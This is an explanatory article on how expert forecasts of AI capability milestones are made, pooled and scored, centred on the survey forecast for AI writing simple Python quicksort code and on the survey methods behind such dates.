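# Expert predictions of AI capability milestones and how they have fared

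## What a capability forecast is and how it is scored

An AI capability forecast states how likely it is that AI systems will be able to do a particular thing by a particular date. Since 2016, AI researchers, practiced forecasters and company leaders have made thousands of these forecasts, and enough of the dates have passed to compare many of them with what happened. One such comparison is widely quoted because it seems to show specialists lagging behind their own field. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a typical version, in which experts in 2023 thought AI would not write simple Python code until 2025, although it could "maybe" do so already. The comparison needs care because 2025 is only the year by which the pooled answers gave one narrowly worded task an even chance, which is compatible with success in 2023.

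### Milestones and 50% years

A milestone is a described task, and a forecast is about when an AI system will first achieve it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on two large surveys of AI researchers, lists 39 milestones, from folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee to writing a story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. Some have a ready-made test. The Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, has set problems and human scores for comparison. Others require considerable judgment to score, such as giving "good answers" to factual questions that have no settled answer (whether the thylacine is extinct, for instance). In the surveys, a milestone counts as met once it is feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in under a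 year if it chose to. A milestone can therefore be met before anyone has built the system, and whoever checks the forecast later has to estimate what a lab could have done.

Few forecasters would commit to a single date for a milestone, but they can give a curve showing the probability that it will have been reached by each future year. The 50% year is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to have been reached as to come later or never. This is not necessarily the most likely single year, and it does not show how uncertain the forecaster is. In the 2023 survey that Grace and colleagues report, the pooled curve for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Reporting only that "experts expect this in 2047" leaves out the early part of the curve, which may matter most for planning.

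Counts of 50% years mislead in a similar way. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) found in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that 20 of the 32 milestones in their 2016 survey had 50% years within the next decade. The number of milestones the respondents expected to be reached by 2026 is the sum of all 32 probabilities for that year, which could be higher or lower than 20.

### One early arrival, and twenty

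Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2025, and it is reached in 2021. The forecast may have been poor, or the forecaster may have judged the odds well and the milestone happened to arrive early. A single outcome can't show which explanation is right. It can conclusively refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, though a milestone that arrives after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance strongly suggests a problem with the forecast.

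Twenty milestones provide more evidence. If each had an even chance of being reached by its 50% year, and the milestones were independent, about ten should have been reached on time. There would be only about a 0.1% chance of seventeen or more being reached on time, so a record like that would be good evidence that the forecasters had set their dates too late.

Real milestones, however, are not independent. Writing an essay, translating a text and answering a factual question all became easier when language models improved, so one unforeseen advance can make a dozen milestones arrive early. Twenty early arrivals from one cause are weaker evidence than twenty independent ones, perhaps much weaker, because forecasters may have missed only one development.

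The timing of the check can also bias the result. In 2023, a milestone with a 50% year of 2030 could have come early but not yet late. Looking only at milestones that have been reached will therefore almost inevitably make forecasters seem too pessimistic. A fair test takes every milestone on the list, fixes one date, and compares how many had been reached by then with the probabilities the forecasters gave for that date.

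### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. If half of a set of milestones are met by their deadlines, a forecaster who gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which milestones are more likely to be met. A prompt in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) therefore pairs calibration with a second aim, giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to those that do not.

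The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, captures both in one number. For each question, code the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability *p*, and square the gap. The score is the mean over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who was certain and wrong every time scores 1. The example below compares two imaginary forecasters, Ana and Ben, on three milestones with a year-end deadline.

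| Milestone | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's squared gap | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win a poker championship | Happened | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | Did not happen | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Did not happen | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1.00 |
| **Brier score (mean)** | | | **0.137** | | **0.333** |

Both leaned the wrong way on the LEGO question. Ana lost little by it because she had been unsure, while Ben's one confident miss cost him more than his two perfect answers could make up. He would have done better to say 50% throughout. That answer leaves a gap of 0.5 whatever happens, and 0.5 squared is 0.25, so 0.25 is what a forecaster earns for knowing nothing. It makes a useful floor when reading published scores. (Brier's original formula counts both possible outcomes and doubles every figure,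 so on that scale the know-nothing score is 0.5.)

The Brier rule squares the error so that forecasters have no incentive to exaggerate. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website that collects public forecasts, describes a naive alternative in which a forecaster's score is simply the probability she gave to what happened, and higher is better. Under that alternative, someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she states 70%, but 0.70 if she states 100%, so she does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier rule, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she states 70% and 0.30 if she states 100%, and no other number gives a lower expected penalty than her real belief. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper.

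Brier scores have two limitations that matter particularly for AI forecasts. First, a 50% year, the number journalists quote most often, gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25 at its own date whether or not the milestone has been reached, so the score gives no information about accuracy. A scorer has to choose a different date and use the probability that the rest of the forecast curve gives for it. Second, scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If a set contains ten milestones that nobody expects this year and none of them happens, almost everyone will get an excellent score. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, published by the public forecasting site, accordingly names as its main measure a relative Brier score, which compares each forecaster with the crowd.

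### Resolution

A forecast can be scored only after someone decides, under stated criteria, whether the event happened. This decision is called the resolution of the question, and for AI milestones it is often the least reliable part of scoring. For example, 80,000 Hours thinks AI could "maybe" do the Python task in 2023 and definitely by 2024, while Scott Alexander dates the same milestone to 2021 in a table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The same forecast can therefore look slightly late or very late, depending on which resolution one accepts.

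Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that when a question is ambiguous, forecasters with opposed views can each claim to have been right. To prevent this, they write the criteria in advance and show them to forecasters along with the question. Even so, they had to drop a question about AI use during school lessons from their analysis because so many people had misread it.

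### Who forecasts, and what they gain by being right

The most quoted forecasts come from one-off surveys of researchers, above all the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run three times with largely identical questions. Respondents are researchers who recently published at leading AI venues. The two venues common to all three rounds, NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML, are among the main machine-learning conferences.

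| Survey | When respondents answered | Whom the organizers invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May 3 to June 28, 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | June 12 to August 3, 2022 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October 5 to 24, 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022, including NeurIPS and ICML | 2,778 | 15% |

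AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the 2022 round as a rerun of the 2016 survey. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organizers of the third round reached 18,459 working email addresses and counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent.

Respondents in 2023 could claim $50, or an equivalent gift to charity, for completing a questionnaire that took an estimated 16 minutes. They had nothing to gain or lose from the accuracy of their forecasts. The survey also appointed no one to judge when a milestone had been met, so later readers have had to decide that themselves. The organizers acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds three common problems with surveys: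 answers shift with the wording, the people who reply may differ from those who do not, and respondents drift toward numbers they have already been shown.

In a forecasting tournament, participants compete over many questions, the organizers fix the resolution criteria beforehand, and accuracy earns money or a place in a ranking. Participants include subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that it brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in 2022 for a tournament on threats to human survival, which also included questions about AI progress. If only the top scorer wins a prize, participants may do best by submitting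 extreme forecasts they don't believe, which undermines the honesty that a proper scoring rule is meant to secure. 80,000 Hours also doubts whether skill at near-term political questions carries over to forecasting a new technology over decades.

Yearly benchmark forecasts address a narrower question. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which developers score AI systems, and forecasters predict the best score any system will have reached by the end of the year. Usually anyone can take part, whether insider or hobbyist. The reward is mostly reputation, since organizers can publish a ranking within about a year of asking. Published results settle the outcome with little need for judgment, although someone still has to decide which runs count. However, a benchmark score is only a proxy for the ability people care about, and a system can get the top score on a coding test but still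 work poorly with other programmers.

A standing panel questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025, and Murphy and colleagues describe its first three rounds, with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The organizers tie pay to accuracy through proper scoring rules. When the answer is a quantity, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, they ask for a range as well as a middle estimate. For a calibrated forecaster, the true figure falls below the 25th percentile estimate about a quarter of the time. Repeating questions also shows who changes their mind, and when. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth round, in which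 panelists again answered a question from the first round. The panel cannot yet score its forecasts for 2030 or 2040. Murphy and colleagues plan to test whether people who do well on short-range questions also hold distinctive views about the long run. This is a reasonable approach, but it leaves open whether those views are more accurate.

Public statements by individuals are the least precise kind of forecast. Prominent researchers and the heads of AI companies often make them in interviews or essays, and often without a probability or a definition clear enough to judge whether they came true. Being right may bring a reputation for foresight, but a company leader benefits from a bold forecast long before its date arrives. 80,000 Hours notes that company leaders are "selected to be bullish" and have funds to raise. It adds that they also see the next generation of systems before anyone else,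 so their incentives are a reason to check their record rather than ignore them. A few individuals attach dates and terms to their predictions and later mark them, which makes these predictions far easier to score than interview remarks.

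## The Python question: what was asked, what was answered, and when models could do it

The 2025 figure came from researchers who were asked about a narrower task than writing simple Python code. Grace and colleagues give the full wording of every milestone in an appendix, and this one is to "write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort." A system that only sorts lists would fail, because it has to write a program that sorts them. The system gets only a definition of a sorted list and a few examples that show quicksort at work on particular lists.

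### Quicksort without the name

Quicksort orders a list by picking one item, called the pivot, and moving everything smaller to its left and everything larger to its right. It then does the same within each side, and stops when no side has more than one item. Take the list 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, 3, with the first item as the pivot. The first round gives 2, 1, 3 on the left, then 5, then 8, 9 on the right. The next round splits the left side around 2 and the right side around 8, and the list is in order. In Python the whole method fits in seven lines:

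```python
def quicksort(items):
    if len(items) <= 1:
        return items
    pivot = items[0]
    smaller = [x for x in items[1:] if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in items[1:] if x >= pivot]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
```

Graders could disagree about even this textbook answer, which is concise and readable but efficient only when the list starts out well shuffled. If the list is already in order, the pivot is always the smallest item, so each round places only that item. With Python's default settings, the program stops with an error on an ordered list of more than about a thousand items.

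In the survey's version of the task, the system gets lists partway through being sorted and has to work out which procedure is sorting them, without being told its name. It needs the intermediate steps because every correct sorting method turns the same jumbled list into the same ordered one, so pairs of lists from before and after could not reveal which method produced them. Someone who asks a chatbot to "write quicksort in Python" has already named the algorithm, and the model may need only to recall it, since quicksort appears in textbooks, lecture notes and many public programs.

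The wording comes from the first survey, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives some idea of the intended meaning. A neighboring milestone is a system that learns to sort very long lists. According to the note beside it, research programs had learned to do this from stack traces, which are step-by-step records of a program as it runs. In 2016, researchers were still working on how a system could learn a procedure from a record of its steps, and people could not yet ask a general-purpose chatbot for code.

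Most people who quote the forecast never see these conditions, because each retelling drops some of them. On their chart, Grace and colleagues shorten the task to "Simple Python code given spec and examples." Scott Alexander's table in Asterisk lists it as "Write Python code to implement algorithms like quicksort," without the specification or the examples. Benjamin Todd's review for 80,000 Hours shortens it to "write simple Python code," which leaves out quicksort as well.

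### What the researchers answered

In 2016 the organizers split the respondents in half. One half said how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). Their median answers were 3, 10 and 20 years, or 2019, 2026 and 2036. The other half were given fixed dates and asked for the probabilities (the fixed-years framing). Their medians were 50% by 2026, 79% by 2036 and 90% by 2066. AI Impacts reports that the second method generally produced later forecasts. For Python, both halves gave a 50% chance by 2026, but the first half expected a 90% chance decades sooner.

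These numbers come from few people. Each respondent saw only four of the 32 tasks, and Grace and colleagues report 36 answers to the Python question in their paper on the 2016 survey. If the two halves were about equal in size, the median of ten years is based on about eighteen researchers' answers. The 2023 survey was much larger, with around 250 answers per task.

The same 2016 paper also gives a different year. It puts the 50% point for Python at 8.2 years, or the second half of 2024, because Grace and colleagues drew a probability curve for each respondent and averaged the curves. A median and an averaged curve can come apart even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three researchers answer in 2016:

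| Respondent | Year of even chance | Probability by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| An optimist | 2018 | 100% |
| A moderate | 2026 | 40% |
| A skeptic | 2030 | 10% |
| **Combined** | **2026 (median)** | **50% (mean)** |

The median takes the middle person's date and ignores how far away the others are. The averaged curve reaches 50% two years earlier because the optimist's certainty counts in full. The averaged curve can also reach 50% later than the median. If three people in 2022 gave 2024, 2025 and 2040 as the years when the probability would reach 50%, the median would be 2025. By 2027 the first two might be at 85% and 65%, but the third could still be at zero, so the averaged curve wouldn't reach 50% until then.

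For the Python task in the 2022 survey, Alexander gives 2025 and Todd gives around 2027, probably because they used different summaries of the answers. Alexander says he works from median predictions, and nearly all the years in his 2016 column match the medians from the fixed-probabilities half of the sample. Todd read his figure from the chart that Grace and colleagues published. He calls its points median estimates, but the caption defines each point as the year when the aggregate distribution reaches 50%. AI Impacts defines the aggregate as the average of the curves from both halves of the sample, so it includes the fixed-years answers, which usually give later dates.

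| Survey | Statistic | 50% year for Python | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Median answer | 2026 | AI Impacts, Asterisk |
| 2016 | Pooled curve | About 2024 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2022 | Median answer | 2025 | Asterisk |
| 2022 | Pooled curve | About 2027 | 80,000 Hours, from the chart |
| 2023 | Pooled curve | About 2025 | 80,000 Hours, from the chart |

The two readings from the chart are approximate, since Grace and colleagues plot the predicted years from the 2022 and 2023 surveys without printing them. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers became slightly more optimistic about Python if judged by the medians, which moved one year earlier, but more pessimistic if judged by the pooled curves, which moved about three years later. Alexander's 2026 and Todd's 2027 are therefore not directly comparable, because they are different kinds of number.

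For 2023 the pooled curve put Python first among all 39 tasks, ahead of high-school history essays and Angry Birds. The researchers evidently thought it was the easiest task, or the closest to being done, so it is an odd example of a task they thought was far away.

### Whether the forecast moved after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third surveys. On Todd's reading, the pooled forecast for Python then came forward by about two years, compared with an average of one year for the 32 repeated tasks. 80,000 Hours takes the general shift as a sign that the success of language models surprised the experts as much as everyone else.

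For Python alone, the evidence of a change is weaker than the chart suggests. Grace and colleagues tested the shift among respondents in the fixed-probabilities half using Yuen's test, which compares averages after discarding the most extreme answers at both ends. Trimming was essential because the organizers recorded "never" as 100 million years in the 2023 data, and one such answer would dominate an ordinary average. After trimming, the 50% point for Python came 2.52 years sooner in 2023 than in 2022. The interval around that estimate runs from −0.65 to 5.69 years, so the data are consistent with both a large change in opinion and none. The p-value is 0.077, so a gap at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time if opinion had not changed.

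Respondents in this half gave the number of years from the survey, and the two surveys were about fifteen months apart. If the test compared those answers directly, which seems likely, they would have dropped by more than a year even if the expected calendar date had not changed. Only a little over a year of the drop would then reflect a change in the expected date.

The change in who took part does not explain much, since respondents from the four venues added in 2023 and those from the two original venues differed by only about 0.4 years on the Python task. Forecasts for other milestones moved more clearly. The one for a *New York Times* bestseller, for example, came forward by 6.06 years (p = 0.004). The case that researchers revised their views after ChatGPT rests on results like that one and on the overall pattern, in which forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and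 later for 11.

### When models could do it

Alexander's table dates the milestone to 2021 but names no system. The obvious candidate is Codex, which OpenAI described in July of that year. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) explains how OpenAI made Codex by further training a GPT language model on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The paper also introduces HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems written to measure the model. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a short English description of what it should do, often with a few sample inputs and outputs. The model writes the rest. An attempt counts as correct only if the program passes every test for that problem.

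Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-3, the general language model OpenAI had released the year before, solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one correct program for 70.2%.

Codex's score of 28.8% is an average over problems of varying difficulty, and the survey asked only for "simple algorithms," so the low score doesn't rule out that the milestone had been reached. The score for 100 attempts is also more relevant here than for most programming, because checking whether a list is in order is trivial and the survey's system is given a specification of what a sorted list is. A lab could therefore have had Codex write many candidate programs, run each one on a few jumbled lists, and kept a short one that worked. This looks well within reach by mid-2021, and the date could fall somewhat before Codex appeared, because a task can count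 as feasible even if it still needs up to a year's work.

HumanEval is still an imperfect test of the milestone. It checks only whether a program gives the right output, so a clumsy, unreadable program can pass. Its examples are sample inputs and outputs, so the results don't show whether Codex could have recovered an algorithm from a record of its steps. The benchmark supports 2021 as the date when models could write short Python programs from a description, but applying that date to the exact survey task requires inferring that Codex could also do what HumanEval didn't test.

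Patrick Levermore (2023), writing for the research group Rethink Priorities, reached a similar date by another route. In February 2023 he reviewed the 2016 milestones and marked "Write good Python code" as achieved. To account for the word "feasible," he assumed that some lab should be able to demonstrate a task within a year of its becoming feasible. He was writing six and a half years after the survey, so his ruling implies that the Python task was feasible by about the start of 2022. The ruling predates GPT-4, so it cannot have depended on that model.

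Levermore calls his judgments somewhat subjective, and he counts only what labs had made public, which would tend to make his dates late. His ruling on Python hurt the 2016 respondents' score. Their medians gave the milestone a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten. Levermore uses the last probability before his cutoff, so he scores them as giving a 10% chance to something that happened, a squared error of 0.81. A straight line between their two answers would have given about 24% at the cutoff, and an error of 0.57. The lower error seems fairer to what they said, though it is still a poor result.

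The evidence was much stronger by the time researchers filled in the next survey, in October 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March and reported that it solved 67% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT. Subscribers could describe a small program in ordinary English and usually get working code with an explanation.

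Todd says models could "maybe" do the task in 2023 and "definitely" in 2024, but he doesn't describe a test that a model failed in 2023 and passed in 2024. If the task is to write ordinary short programs, his answer is probably two years too late. His "maybe" makes more sense as a hedge about the survey's unusual conditions.

### The stricter reading

One can reasonably argue that no model had met the bar in October 2023. People who asked a chatbot for quicksort that year were naming the algorithm, which the survey does not give, and HumanEval did not test whether GPT-4 could infer the method from half-sorted lists. However, GPT-4 very likely could have done so, because quicksort leaves a recognizable pattern and teaching materials are full of worked traces like the one above. The survey also describes the task as writing "code that sorts a list," so a grader might well accept a tidy program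 that used another sorting method.

A deeper objection is that a model trained on thousands of copies of quicksort may be reproducing it from its training data, whatever the prompt leaves out. Programmers were still arguing about this in 2026, during a debate over whether the Debian software project should accept AI-assisted contributions. Salvo Tomaselli had written that a human can produce quicksort after seeing no implementations of it, while a language model needs to see millions. The reply, *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), concedes that at least one human did this, Tony Hoare, who invented the algorithm in 1959. It then asks what share of the other people who have written quicksort had never seen it before. Presumably that share is very small, so a rule that disqualified models for prior exposure would also disqualify nearly every programmer.

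The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the survey question could be about invention even if few humans would pass. The answer depends on what "only" means. If the system may know nothing beyond the specification and the examples, the task is impossible, since a few half-sorted lists contain no information about how to write Python. The system must have learned the language somewhere, and most collections of Python code include sorting programs. In a coherent strict version, the system would learn from ordinary code with every sorting algorithm removed, and then have to work out quicksort from the traces.

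A lab could have run that experiment in 2023, but it is hard to say how it would have turned out. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which included solutions to many published exercises. The scores of Codex and GPT-4 are therefore some evidence that models could write short programs they had not memorized, although many of the problems closely resemble familiar ones. Working out a recursive method (one that applies itself to smaller and smaller pieces) from its traces is harder than most HumanEval problems. A well-resourced lab with a year to work on it would probably have succeeded, perhaps by training a model specifically on traces of other algorithms, but nobody had demonstrated this by October 2023.

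The lack of flawless code seems the weakest reason for saying that the milestone was still open. A strict grader could also reject a program that fails on an empty list or runs very slowly on one that is already sorted. But the question doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or which edge cases it must handle, and many working programmers would readily write the seven-line version above.

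On balance, models reached this milestone in 2021 on the ordinary reading of the question, and had probably reached it by the time of the survey even on the strictest coherent reading, though that is unproven. A forecast of 2025 is reasonable only on the strict reading. Some respondents may have read the question that way, but the published results don't distinguish them from people who were unaware of what the models could do.

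### The claim, corrected

The survey had no good way to record that a task was already done. Grace and colleagues kept every 2016 task on the list, whether or not they thought AI had achieved it. They asked half the respondents how many years remained and the other half for probabilities at dates at least ten years away. A respondent who believed that models could already do the Python task had to answer zero years or give probabilities of 100%. Respondents who were unsure therefore made the pooled year later, and nobody could offset their answers by giving a date before October 2023. A result of about 2025 is close to the earliest this method could produce when respondents disagreed.

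AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 collectively gave a 50% chance that by about 2025 a leading lab could build a system that writes clean Python for a simple algorithm, given only a specification and examples of the algorithm in action. Models had been writing short Python programs from plain descriptions since 2021, so the forecast was probably too late, but no one had publicly tested the exact task. As of late 2026, coding agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

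## How the survey turns many answers into one year

The pooled date of about 2025 for Python may not match any respondent's own answer. Grace and colleagues used the same procedure for every task in the 2023 survey, turning about 250 answers into one curve. AI Impacts has since run a fourth round, reported in its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its *FAQ* on methods describes all the rounds as very similar.

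### From three numbers to a curve

For each task, a respondent's answer consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability, which can be plotted as three points on a graph of probability against time. Half the respondents were given dates 10, 20 and 50 years away and estimated the probability for each. The other half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated the year for each. Each respondent had the same framing throughout.

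The organizers removed 555 answers in which the probabilities fell over time, because a task that is feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20. They removed another 117 because the three probabilities added up to 100% and the same people had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These respondents had probably been dividing 100% among the dates. Most of the other exclusions were incomplete answers. In total, the filters removed at most 1,356 of the 17,793 answers about milestones, or under 8%. "Never" counted as a valid answer. The organizers replaced it with the longest time any other respondent had given in the 2022 survey, and with 100 million years in the 2023 survey.

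Three points don't show what a person believes about the other years, so Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each answer. The gamma distribution is a standard way to describe waiting times. If a task needs three breakthroughs, which come at random with an average wait of four years for each, the gamma distribution gives the probability that the third has arrived by any given date. It has two settings, the number of events (called the shape) and the average wait for each (the scale), and the shape need not be a whole number. Every gamma curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey and climbs toward 100% without reaching it. A curve with a low shape climbs fastest at the start, while one with a high shape stays nearly flat for a while and then climbs steeply around one date.

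The fitting program picks the shape and scale that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three probabilities. Two settings can match two points exactly, but usually not three. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) reanalyzed the 2023 data and found that some curves match two of the points and miss the third badly. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski also objects that the organizers never justified choosing the gamma distribution. But when he replaced it with curves that pass through all three points, the pooled results hardly changed, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

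### Averaging the curves

The next step is to average everyone's probabilities at each date:

F(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ Fᵢ(*t*)

Here Fᵢ(*t*) is the probability, on person *i*'s curve, that the task will be feasible within *t* years, and *N* is the number of people. The 50% year is the year when F(*t*) reaches 0.5.

An invented example shows how this works. It uses the simplest gamma curve, with a shape of one, which is called the exponential. On this curve, a milestone that has not yet arrived is equally likely to arrive in any coming year. If *m* is the person's median, meaning the number of years until an even chance, the curve is

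F(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

Suppose that one person has a median of 2 years and another has a median of 10.

| Years after the survey | First person (median 2) | Second person (median 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 13% | 31% |
| 4.1 | 76% | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 88% | 34% | 61% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 73% |

The pooled curve reaches 50% after about 4.1 years. Averaging the two medians instead gives 6 years, by which time the pooled probability is 61%.

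Averaging the years that respondents gave would not produce a useful forecast. One question concerned full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Adamczewski reports that respondents in the fixed-probabilities half gave a median of 70 years until an even chance of FAOL, but a mean of about 784,000 years, because a few had said "never." When the organizers average probabilities instead, a person who says "never" adds 0% at every date, and Grace and colleagues found that the exact number used for "never" made no difference. These answers still lower the curve in later years. Adamczewski calculates that the averaged FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843.

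Adamczewski also considers pooling the answers with the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to confident forecasts but doesn't work when people answer 0% or 100%, as many did. He chooses the median, which is the middle probability at each date, though he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

### When almost half say it is done

The choice between mean and median matters most when respondents disagree about whether a task is already feasible. In a second invented example, 45% of respondents say that it is, and everyone else has an exponential curve with a median of 10 years. The pooled curve then starts at about 45% and needs only five more percentage points:

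0.45 + 0.55 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/10)) = 0.5

This gives *t* ≈ 1.4 years, so a survey taken in October 2023 would report early 2025 as the 50% year, although nobody in the example holds that view. Almost half think the task has already been done, and the rest give it an even chance by October 2033.

The table below varies the share of people who say the task is done and keeps the median of the others at 10 years.

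| Share who say "already done" | 50% date, averaging the curves | 50% date, taking the median curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | August 2028 | October 2033 |
| 40% | Mid-2026 | October 2033 |
| 45% | Early 2025 | October 2033 |
| 55% | October 2023 | October 2023 |

Averaging moves the date steadily earlier as more respondents say the task is done, while the median stays at 2033 until they form a majority and then drops by ten years. A reader couldn't tell from either result that the respondents had split into two camps.

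The real Python result could have arisen this way. Nearly half of the respondents could have known that models could already write such code, and the pooled date would still have been about 2025, so the date alone is poor evidence that AI researchers as a group had missed it. The example doesn't show that this happened, because the pooled date would be the same if every respondent had a median of 1.4 years, in which case nobody would have thought the task was done, or if a third had called it done and the others had a median of about 3.3 years.

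A slow climb in the pooled curve suggests that respondents disagree, but it can also come from people who agree with one another and are all very unsure. In the 45% example, the curve takes more than 11 years to reach 75%. It would take less than three if everyone had an exponential curve with a median of 1.4 years. Only the individual responses, which AI Impacts has published in anonymized form, could show which explanation is right. Anyone can use them to count how many people in the fixed-probabilities half answered zero years for Python, but that count would not show how many of the later answers came from a strict reading of the question.

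### Why ten years is too far away

The fixed-years half of the responses would help little with that count, because the earliest date was ten years after the survey. Respondents had to answer 100% for all three dates whether they were sure that models could already write the Python code or sure that models would be able to in five years.

The curve fitted to those three answers can't recover the difference. Any gamma curve that rises almost all the way before the tenth year fits them nearly perfectly, whether it rises in the first month or the sixth year. The date such a person contributes to the pooled curve therefore depends largely on how the fitting program chooses among equally good curves.

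Less certain answers have a similar problem. Suppose a respondent gives a 90% chance within ten years. An exponential curve through that point has a median of 3.0 years and reaches 99% at twenty years. A gamma curve with a shape parameter of four through the same point has a median of 5.5 years and reaches 99.9% at twenty years. Most of the evidence about which median is closer to the respondent's view then comes from whether they wrote 99% or 100% for twenty years, and that difference may be only rounding.

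These details matter a great deal for Python, though they hardly matter for a milestone decades away. Adamczewski found that the choice of curve makes little difference, but that is less reassuring for Python because the pooled results he presents are for human-level performance and whole occupations. An additional date one or two years ahead would have separated many of these answers.

### Asking for dates or for probabilities

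Asking about fixed years produced later forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although a respondent with a settled opinion should give the same curve in either framing. The difference is easiest to see for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, the pooled curve reached 50% after 17 years for the half of respondents given fixed probabilities and after 34 years for the half given fixed years. The combined curve reached 50% after 24 years, which gives the published date of 2047.

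The same pattern appears before any curve fitting. These are the median raw answers that Adamczewski reports:

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until 10%, 50% and 90% | Fixed years: probability at each date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

(The last date is 40 years for HLMI and 50 for everything else because of a mistake in an earlier survey, which the organizers kept so that the rounds would be comparable.)

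Adamczewski gives a starker example for the job of retail salesperson. Among people asked about 2043, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines could fully take over the job by then. Among people asked to name the year when that chance would reach 50%, 2043 was at the 85th percentile of answers, so a typical view in the first group would have been unusually late in the second. The organizers assigned the framings at random, and the samples were too large for chance differences between the groups to produce such a gap.

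In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues write that they do not know which framing is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. That seems fair without evidence either way, but it means the published date depends partly on the survey's design. If the organizers had used only one framing, they would have reported a date for HLMI of about 2040 or about 2057.

### Every task, or every occupation

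Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. The pooled 50% year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues call the 69-year gap surprising, because an occupation is either made up of tasks or is itself a complex task. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. Both definitions include an instruction to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys, and in 2022 it was 104 years.

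The organizers say they don't know the cause, but one of several possibilities they offer is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. This probably accounts for a small part of the gap at most. Adamczewski calculates that the pooled HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110. For disruption alone to lower that to about 50%, respondents would have to see roughly a three-in-eight chance that some disaster would prevent full automation by then.

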